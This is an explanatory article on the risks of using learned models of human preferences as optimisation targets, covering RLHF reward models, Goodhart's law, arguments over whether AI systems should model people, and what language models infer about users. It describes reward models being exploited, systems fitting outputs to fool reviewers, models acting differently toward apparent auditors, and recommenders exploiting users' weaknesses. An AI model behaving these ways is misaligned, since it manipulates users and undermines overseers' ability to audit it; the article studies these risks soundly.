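# Risks of using AI models of human preferences as optimisation targets

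## What a preference model is and what it means to optimise it

A preference model is a learned function that predicts what a person or group would choose, approve of or rate highly. It takes a question and a candidate answer, or a user and a video, and returns a number. A higher number means people are more likely to favour that answer or video. A preference model is one kind of human model, meaning any representation of human preferences, beliefs or behaviour inside an AI system. Developers build preference models because human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, while a trained network can estimate it on demand.

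As of 2026, social media companies and developers of chat assistants rely heavily on preference models. Assistant developers use them in post-training, the stage that turns a network that only continues text into one that answers requests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes the common arrangement, in which developers train a preference model on human feedback and then use its output to fine-tune the assistant. According to the study, developers now also generate training data from written specifications, but human feedback keeps a central role. Social media companies use similar predictions to decide what people see. Meta's *Ranking and content*, which explains the Facebook feed, describes a series of personalised predictions about which posts a user will find most relevant and valuable.

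Most of the problems arise when a developer uses a preference model's prediction as a target, so that another process searches for whatever raises the predicted score.

### Training on paired comparisons

In the standard method, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The question was whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The question, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one training example.

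One reason to ask raters to compare answers instead of giving marks out of ten is that a rater may be confident about which of two answers is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

Training then needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The network gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

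$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose an untrained network scores both South African answers at 0. The gap is zero, so the predicted probability of either choice is 0.5. The loss for this pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.69 here. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. If the score for the Ramaphosa answer rises to 1.5 and the score for the Zuma answer falls to −0.5, the gap is 2, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rater had chosen the Zuma answer, the same scores would have produced a loss of 2.13, and training would have pushed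 them back together.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 give the same 0.88, so a raw score of 1.5 does not measure how good an answer is. Zhao therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream.

The scores also combine different people's preferences. If 73 out of 100 raters choose one answer over another, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. The gap is the same whether all 100 lean mildly towards that answer or 73 are certain of it and 27 are certain of the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on whom the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they chose, and do not recover a neutral "human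 preference".

The labels are not ground truth either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements that people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The network can also add errors. In experiments for *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers swapped words for near-synonyms until a reward model reversed its ranking of two answers whose meaning had stayed the same. Because the researchers searched for such cases deliberately, the result shows that reversals exist but not how often ordinary text triggers them.

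### From prediction to reward

A preference model becomes a reward model when developers use its output as the training signal for another system, called the policy. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward formula by hand. The researchers also had to keep collecting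 new comparisons during training, partly to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

For language models, developers usually add a brake. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Zhao proves that the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one.

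If the two South African answers, whose scores differ by 2, are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, the policy gives the higher-scoring one 62% of the time with $\beta = 4$, 88% with $\beta = 1$, and 98% with $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the probability of the lower-scoring answer.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score. Measures of it include the policy's distance from the reference policy and the number of candidates a system searches before it keeps the best. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Its derivation starts from the same two formulas, so people's recorded choices still define the target.

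### Three uses of one model

A hypothetical assistant helps people plan their weeks. Every Sunday evening, it asks each user to rate the week's help from 0 to 10. A model trained on earlier weeks predicts each user's rating, and the assistant chooses its suggestions to raise the predicted rating. The model learns from ratings instead of pairwise comparisons, which changes little besides the loss function. One user, Marta, has a tax return to finish.

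The developers can use the model just to predict Marta's reaction. On Wednesday it forecasts 6.8, on Sunday Marta gives a 7, and the developers record an error of 0.2. The forecast doesn't affect what Marta sees during the week, so a bad prediction does little harm, and the developers can detect it from Sunday's rating.

The same forecast can inform someone else's decision. The assistant shows Marta two plans, one in which she finishes the return tonight (predicted rating 6.4) and one in which she leaves it until next week (7.9), and she chooses between them. She knows about the fine for late filing, which will arrive long after Sunday, and can give it whatever weight she likes. This protects her only as long as she really makes the decision. If she always takes the plan with the higher rating, or if a product manager does so on behalf of every user, the result is the same as having the assistant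 maximise the predicted rating.

Finally, the forecast can be the score to maximise. The assistant drafts fifty suggestions, scores them all and sends Marta the top one. Alternatively, the developers use the predicted rating as a reward in training, so that the assistant becomes more likely to produce high-scoring suggestions.

The model is the same in all three cases, and so is its accuracy over an average week. Maximisation changes which of its errors matter. Suppose that each of the fifty suggestions would lead to a rating of 7, and that the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average forecast is then correct, but the highest of the fifty will be about 8.1, because the suggestion with the top score is the one with the largest upward error. Marta loses nothing in this case, since all the suggestions are equally good. She does lose if the model tends to overrate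 something that is bad for her, such as putting off the tax return.

The nearest real counterpart runs on Facebook. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduced the answers to two classes and trained a small model to predict them. Its precision is 63.2%, against 48.3% for the earlier rule of thumb, so more than a third of the videos it marks as good matches are not good matches according to users' own answers. The ranking system uses the prediction as one of several inputs, giving some videos a modest boost and demoting others. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement grew by 5.2%.

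These are good results from mild optimisation. The rise in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same survey provided both the training target and the measure of success. The 0.34% fall in violations of the platform's content rules is more independent evidence, though the fall is small.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is the measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. Marta's assistant uses two. The predicted rating stands in for the actual rating, which stands in for whether the assistant helped. More data can make the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't help when a user gives a 9 on Sunday and regrets the week a month later. Sharma and colleagues raise this problem for chat assistants, arguing that most preference datasets record short-term preferences, so optimising against them may fail people's long-term interests.

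Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once someone uses it as a target. It originated in British monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls work at the Bank of England around 1970 on the demand for money, meaning how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked quite stable. The Bank cited this as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending and relying on interest rates, and the new regime began in 1971. Within a couple of years broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, was growing far faster than the relation predicted, while narrow money kept to its old pattern. Critics blamed lax policy for the growth in broad money, but Goodhart thinks the new regime itself caused much of it, because it led banks to compete for deposits by offering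 better rates.

Similarly, in other countries, the relation generally failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its main indicator. Goodhart turned this into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, which the same bank published in 1986, cites later research across developed economies in which targeted measures of money again behaved differently from untargeted ones.

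The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. He argued that the more officials use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one example, police departments were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of them probably committed by someone else, which distorted both the statistic and the sentencing.

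In both stories, people changed their behaviour because they stood to gain, but a reward model can fail without anyone trying to exploit it. Selecting hard for a high score is enough to find its errors, as with the fifty suggestions. The definition includes "tends to" because a proxy can work well under light optimisation, as Meta's seems to, and then fail under heavier optimisation. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true value begins to fall.

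### The person who gives the score

Campbell's point about distorted processes applies directly here, because a preference model measures a person and the system that uses the model also talks to that person. The risk is to human agency, meaning a person's ability to form their own judgements, act on their own values and affect what happens to them.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into a view of nature and economic need that is not their own, or draft a public comment for them that does not express what they think. Any one of these can happen without the others. The researchers use "agency" more narrowly, to mean acting effectively in the world, and point out that someone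 can do that while serving values instilled by manipulation.

Optimising a preference model raises several questions for anyone who designs or judges a system like Marta's assistant. One is whether a predicted 9 still means the same thing after the assistant has searched or trained for it as it did when the model was only used to predict her ratings. Another is whether the assistant raises its score by changing what Marta wants, for instance by teaching her to expect less from a week. Such a change is called a preference shift, and even a perfectly accurate model offers no protection against it, because Marta's new rating is sincere.

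Marta may gladly hand over her planning, and may lose control of her week as a result. Sharma and colleagues count deference as harmful only if it leaves the person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Marta could give a 9 on Sunday whether or not her deference is harmful in this sense.

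## Deciding how much the system should know about people

Before collecting any ratings, the developers of Marta's assistant have to decide whether it needs a model of her. A simpler planner could work from her calendar, her deadlines and an estimate of how long each task takes. It would schedule her tax return for a free evening before the due date, without predicting whether she would like that. A model that predicts her ratings would make the plans fit her better, but it would also give the assistant the information it needs to please her without helping her.

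### Audits by people the system has modelled

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for leaving models of people out of AI systems. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but much of the argument applies to narrower systems.

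Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving or rejecting a proposal with limited time and information. A model trained on human approval learns the evaluation procedure. Their main example is an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on made-up city data, then on stranger data, and each time it returns a reasonable-looking design with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it models people. If the system has information about track, timetables and costs but none about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it also has information about what reviewers approve of, the design may be partly fitted to them, and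 they have only their own judgement to detect this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system produces 1,000 designs, 100 of them good, and that reviewers pass 95 of the good ones. The chance that a passed design is good then depends on how many of the 900 bad designs the reviewers also pass.

| Share of bad designs that pass | Bad designs passing | Good designs passing | Share of passing designs that are good |
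|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 20% | 180 | 95 | 35% |
| 50% | 450 | 95 | 17% |

In the top row, the system has no information about its reviewers, and their mistakes are ordinary oversights. In the bottom row, it has learned what they like, but the reviewers are no more careless than before. They would notice only that the overall pass rate had risen from 14% to 55%, which looks like progress.

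Knowing about people may also help the system produce better designs. If half of the bad designs pass, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% before 68% of the passing designs were good again. That is a large increase, but it is possible for a task like transit, where a designer who doesn't know when people travel will produce mostly bad designs. An easier remedy is to add a check that the system has not modelled, such as a simulation of journey times. If that check also passes 95% of good designs and 5% of bad ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers', then 80% of the designs that pass both checks are good, even in the bottom row.

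Some of the problem remains even if a system has no human models. Developers who reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from training, because developers revise a system far less often than training updates it.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of preference training to text, describes a case like the one in the bottom row. After training on raters' comparisons of summaries, a language model wrote summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. A crude baseline that always copied the first three sentences also beat the human-written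 summaries, 89% of the time for news and 97% for Reddit.

The researchers concluded that raters were not judging the kind of quality the model was meant to learn, possibly because copying is quick to check. Copied sentences are usually true, and when the researchers checked 30 news summaries, 29 were accurate. Collecting more ratings could not have revealed the mismatch, because ratings were also the training target, as in Meta's Reels test; it was found by counting copied sentences, a measure nobody had trained on.

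Marta's Sunday rating has the same weakness when it is used as an audit. Whether she filed her tax return on time is a better check, as long as the developers keep it out of the training data.

### When the objective is wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that knows what people want, because the very worst outcomes for people depend on that knowledge. They would like every design close to the intended one to be safe too, since a first AGI may differ from its intended design if its developers were confused or made a coding error.

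Kumar and Garrabrant use a flipped sign as a toy example of an error in encoding a system's values. This error makes a puzzle solver avoid solving puzzles, but it makes a system designed to satisfy human preferences pursue what people like least.

The OpenAI researchers describe exactly this bug in their 2019 paper. They were training a language model to continue stories in a positive, happy tone, and had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. One night, after a change to the code, the sign of the reward flipped. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the brake that keeps a model close to ordinary language. The net effect was to maximise

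$$-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

so the model looked for the lowest-rated text that still read as natural English. It soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep, and found out only when training had finished. They suggested borrowing the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, which would let any rater stop a training run that had gone wrong.

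The accident ruined one training run. It confirms that inverted objectives occur in practice, and that the better the system has learned what people dislike, the worse the result. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since anyone who read a single output would have noticed the fault. A partial error, such as too much weight on one part of the score, would be harder to spot. With a flipped sign, a calendar planner would schedule Marta's tax return after the deadline, which is bad but obvious, while a rating model would search for whatever she would hate most.

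Kumar and Garrabrant's second risk from bugs is manipulation. A good psychological model of people helps a system predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to different behaviour. They think only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. Experiments are needed to find out how readily training makes that change, and where influence becomes manipulation depends partly on how manipulation is defined.

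Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a system accurately encodes someone's values and cares about satisfying them, an outsider can gain leverage over it by threatening those values. They call this a bug because they blame it on inadequate security. But any person or system with known goals can be threatened this way, and a system that didn't care about its users' values would not clearly be better.

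Two further concerns depend on how lifelike the model of a person becomes. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally. Such a model might also contain unexpected agents, parts that pursue their own goals, because one way to predict a goal-directed reasoner is to run something similar. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises the second risk only slightly. Neither concern is very serious for a network that outputs one number between 0 and 10 for Marta's Sunday.

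### Why people are hard to leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive, and they list four difficulties. The first is usefulness. A system that proves theorems or builds materials atom by atom has no information about what people need, so somebody has to turn human problems into tasks that can be stated without referring to people, and it is unclear how to do this.

A system can also come to model people without its developers noticing. A transit system serves passengers, so the task of designing one is hard to state without describing people. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who designed them.

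Written objectives are also fragile, because they usually leave out something people care about. Marta's calendar planner would schedule her tax return for the evening of her daughter's birthday unless somebody had thought to write a rule against it. Developers turned to learned human models partly to avoid writing all those rules. Finally, imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well at some tasks, and doing so could give the system a lot of information about human preferences.

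Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which at the start. Deciding early is sound advice, since removing knowledge from a trained system is much harder than never putting it there. But their audit argument doesn't show that the choice must be all or nothing. In the table above, reducing the share of bad designs that pass from 50% to 20% doubles the value of a pass. A system that knows a good deal about passengers and little about its reviewers gets most of the benefit.

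### Whether the task or the feedback decides

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a February 2021 conversation about this question between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah began by claiming that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. For example, a system that designs better physics experiments will learn mostly physics even if people grade its work, while a system that does sales and marketing will learn about people wherever its feedback comes from.

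Garrabrant replied that this holds for feedback on results, but many safety proposals also have people give feedback on the process, meaning how the system reached its answer. One is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a system learns from human experts who have AI helpers. No one has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of humans, so such feedback contains a lot of information about the people who give it. Shah accepted the point and suggested, with numbers made up on the spot, that process feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a marketing system.

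Garrabrant considered modelling people "close" to manipulating them partly because a system might slip from one into the other, but mainly because an overseer looking inside the system could not tell them apart. Garrabrant guessed that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. Overseers might therefore be able to enforce a ban on thinking about people, but not a ban on manipulation.

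The ban makes the system harder to oversee. If people give no feedback on the process, the system has to learn to reason through trial and error, much as evolution did, and may end up reasoning in ways nobody can follow. Shah thought a science-only system would be safer as long as it was only somewhat more capable than people, because a system that knows little about people will struggle to deceive them. For a far more capable system, Shah preferred human oversight. Such a system might seek more resources, start learning about the outside world and very quickly work out how people behave, without anyone having taught it to act in their interests.

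Garrabrant and Shah eventually agreed that using human feedback and building systems that don't model people carry different kinds of risk. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both approaches, since few were working on the second. Shah estimated that the human feedback approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work, but still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

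Garrabrant's boundary is most convincing where developers control everything the system learns from. A Go program can learn entirely by playing against itself, and Shah gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example of scientific work without human modelling. But both programs are narrow, and an audience member pointed out that a system unable to deal with people would probably be uncompetitive. Garrabrant had no detailed account of how such a system would solve the larger problem, but suggested it might help develop brain-scanning technology.

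Shah's rule works well for a system trained from scratch on one task. It works less well for a general language model, which learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it a particular job. Predicting what people write depends heavily on knowledge of people, and the model keeps that knowledge even when a user asks about physics. In 2021, another audience member asked how anyone could keep knowledge of people out of a network trained on a huge collection of YouTube videos. Kumar and Garrabrant had expected an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people, which is the kind of data the industry went on to use.

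### What language models infer about their users

Language models pick up information about human preferences even when they aren't trained on preferences. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) used embeddings, the lists of numbers an OpenAI model uses to represent text. The researchers reduced each list to a single number and used it to predict which of two situations is better for the person in it. The predictions were right 73.7% of the time, almost as often as those of an older language model trained specifically on the test's examples (74.6%).

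A chatbot may model the particular person it is talking to, as well as people in general. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a model of the individual user in a Llama chatbot. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a trait from a network's internal activity, and could identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 94% to 98%.

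These figures don't establish that the probes found a model of the user, though they may have. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple text classifier, which counts words and letter sequences and uses no language model, on the same conversations. It scored 98% for age, the same as the probe, and 97% for education, against the probe's 96%. Other language models had written the conversations as role-plays to display each trait, so the wording alone was enough to identify it.

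Editing a model's internal state is a stronger test than reading it, because a change in behaviour shows that the model uses the information. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. Most of the conversations were real chats or adversarial prompts. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user wanted the truth or just confirmation. The researchers then compressed the model's internal activity into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first.

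When the researchers shifted the 128 numbers towards a different value of an attribute, Llama's answers about the user flipped 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the usual editing method and 13% for a random change of the same size. The edits also affected ordinary output, such as which film the model recommended. Changing the model's estimate of a user's intentions changed how often it refused the same requests.

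The edits were imprecise. Attributes the researchers had not targeted flipped 37% of the time on average, and one of the three models reacted strongly even to random changes. The researchers had also chosen the attributes themselves. Still, Garg's objection doesn't apply to this result, because wording alone cannot explain why an answer changes when the text stays fixed.

Switching to another language model would probably not help a developer avoid all this. Holmov and colleagues found that the three models represent users in similar ways. When the researchers transferred one model's representation of a user to another, the second model's estimate changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random mapping. All three models also started from much the same default user, a middle-income, apolitical European man with good intentions,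 although only the good intentions came with high confidence.

A model can act on a wrong picture of the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) had the language model Kimi guess the traits of the real people behind 7,481 conversations in PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president. Kimi beat the baseline of always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two other models did somewhat better than that baseline in some of the later layers, but fell far short of the near-perfect scores on role-played conversations. Marta's assistant may therefore adapt its advice to traits she doesn't have. A developer who wants to prevent this has to check what the model infers as well as what it has been told.

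A system may also make inferences about its auditors. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports that leading models can recognise certain users, sometimes because coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the model's context and sometimes from writing style alone. When the user appears to be a particular well-known AI researcher, or to work for certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects vary between models and between individuals, and they don't show that any model is trying to fool its auditors. But if a model responds differently to an auditor, the audit no longer measures what ordinary users get, which is a mild version of the transit problem. Auditors can reduce the problem by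 testing from ordinary accounts and removing names and addresses, although their writing style may still identify them.

### What remains of the choice

A developer can build a system with almost no model of humans for some tasks, such as predicting protein structures, playing Go or producing a timetable that a program can check against fixed requirements. For a system that talks to people, the developer will almost certainly start from a language model that already contains a general model of people and forms some estimate of each user. The developer must then decide how much more information about people to add and how the system may use this information.

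Marta's developers could give the scheduling to the calendar planner and use the language model only to understand her requests and explain the plan. The planner needs deadlines, durations and free hours. Marta can add that she dislikes paperwork after nine in the evening, and she can see and delete that entry. At first, the plans will be worse than those of a system that has learned from a year of her ratings, because she will forget to mention things. Some users won't enter any preferences. But the developers can check each plan against rules that don't depend on whether she liked it.

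Showing users what the model has inferred about them would help with the inferences developers can't remove. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that shows the chatbot's current estimate of the user next to the conversation, with a confidence percentage, and lets the user correct it. If the model has inferred that Marta is a man, she can correct that and have the answer regenerated. However, the display is only as accurate as the probes that produce its estimates. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on conversations in which users stated their traits outright. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations, but only about 0.4 on estimates that models had formed from natural conversations. Developers would need to test such a display on real conversations before showing it to Marta.

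A model that predicts her ratings is a separate addition, and they should be able to name the suggestions it would improve before they build it. If they build it, they can limit it to her reactions to plans. They can leave out her mood, her loneliness and how easily she gives in, because that information would be more useful for influencing her than for planning her week. They should also keep some measures of success, such as missed deadlines, away from the model and the people who tune it.

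## Checking what the model has learned about people

Marta's developers can test the rating model's forecasts against her actual ratings from weeks that were not in its training data. Even very accurate forecasts do not show whether a week she rates 9 is better for her than a week she rates 6.

### Four measures that can disagree

Developers can watch what Marta chooses, ask her what she wants, ask her how she feels, or find out what she endorses after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Economists call the evidence from choices revealed preferences and the evidence from answers stated preferences. In the week of the tax return, the four might come out like this:

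| Measure | What the developers record | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | On Wednesday, Marta picks the plan that leaves the return until next week | Postponing |
| Stated want | In her settings, she once wrote that she wants her paperwork done on time | Filing |
| Reported feeling | She rates the week 8, while weeks with paperwork usually get a 6 | Postponing |
| Endorsement on reflection | Six weeks later, with the fine in front of her, she would rather have filed | Filing |

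The rating model learns only from the third row, and none of the four is automatically right. Some choices are habits or slips. Some stated wants are things people think they ought to want. If Marta writes that she wants to run at six every morning but never does, a plan based on her choices may suit her better. Ratings vary with mood and expectations, and reflection comes late, with hindsight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that preferences exist at several layers and that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

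### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data on Marta's behaviour would show what she really wants. They describe a person using a reward function $R$, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to work back to $R$.

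Suppose that Marta can either file the return or postpone it each evening, and always postpones. At least four accounts fit:

| Account | Value of filing | Value of postponing | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the better option | Postponing |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | Takes the worse option | Filing |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Postpones whatever the values are | Either |
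| Present-biased | −3 (effort now) | −5 (fine later) | Counts later costs at half, so the fine feels like −2.5 | Filing |

The anti-rational account reverses the signs of both the rewards and the planner. These reversals cancel, so it predicts the same behaviour as the rational account in every situation, but an assistant that acted on one account would do the opposite of an assistant that acted on the other.

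More observation can rule out some accounts. If Marta could commit herself on Monday to an activity for Friday, and she chose filing, that would be evidence of present bias. But the present-biased account also has an anti-rational twin, which predicts the same commitment. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even with that knowledge, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

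When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts are all close to the minimum length, since each takes only a few extra instructions once the behaviour is given. A realistic account needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number has a stronger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than on what they will pay for wine. Choosing the simplest account therefore favours the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal support for their conjecture that realistic accounts are long, but they prove their other results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

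People routinely infer what others want, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour. They argue that these assumptions cannot be learned from observation. Developers also have to add such assumptions to a model, and each option has drawbacks.

The usual assumption is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Suppose Marta postpones on 80% of evenings. If $U$ is the value of an option and $k$ is how reliably she picks the better one, then

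$$P(\text{postpone}) = \sigma\big(k\,(U_{\text{postpone}} - U_{\text{file}})\big) = 0.8,$$

which fixes only the product of $k$ and the gap in value, at about 1.39. With $k = 1$, postponing is better by 1.39, and with $k = -1$ it is worse by 1.39. The Bradley–Terry model is this formula with $k$ set to 1, so standard preference training already contains the assumption. It deals well with random slips, but it turns any mistake that Marta makes regularly into a preference.

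Developers can instead build in a specific bias, such as counting later costs at half their value. In the present-biased account, any weight below 0.6 on later costs explains why Marta always postpones, so her behaviour doesn't determine the weight. If filing costs her 6 rather than 3, postponing is the right choice and she has no bias to correct. Developers may also leave out a bias that nobody has discovered.

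In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which people make good use of limited time and attention. A decision that Marta made after twenty minutes of thought is then stronger evidence than one she made in two seconds. The assumption excludes the anti-rational accounts, and the researchers think it may avoid the proof's conclusion. However, developers need to estimate how much effort thinking takes her, and they may mistake a compulsion for a sensible shortcut.

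Finally, developers can treat some of Marta's statements as correct, such as what she says about a week once its consequences are known. This is probably the best option for an assistant that can ask her. But according to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so Marta's answers will partly reflect how the developers word theirs.

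### A recommender that knows values or weaknesses

A system can predict Marta better if it knows what she values, and also if it knows where her judgement fails. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compared the effects of the two kinds of knowledge in a simulation. Each day a system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five features of a video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five relate to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

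$$P(\text{watches to the end}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}, \qquad \text{value to the user} = 10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2.$$

Zero is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. Tricks make people watch but add no value.

In an invented example, a system that maximises completed views picks the less valuable of two videos. The first video suits the user well but has few tricks that work ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$, $\Delta_p^2 = 0.70$), so the user finishes it 47% of the time, and it is worth +5. The second, which the system picks, suits the user less well but has the right tricks ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$, $\Delta_p^2 = 0.10$), so the user finishes it 78% of the time, and it is worth −5.

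The averages over 150 simulated users show the same pattern. One system had access to users' preferences and irrationalities and maximised viewing. Users finished about 77% of its videos, and the average value to them was about −2.4. When a system with the same information instead picked the video each user would most prefer, users finished 46%, but the average value was about +3.

Two other systems each started with partial knowledge, one of users' preferences and the other of their irrationalities, and learned the rest from what users watched. They were equally good at getting videos watched, because the formula treats the two kinds of feature alike. But the system that started with preferences did users the least harm of all the view-maximising systems, since at first it could only attract them with videos they liked. Its recommendations became worse for users as it learned their irrationalities.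 The system that started with irrationalities exploited them as much as it could at first, then improved somewhat as it learned what users liked.

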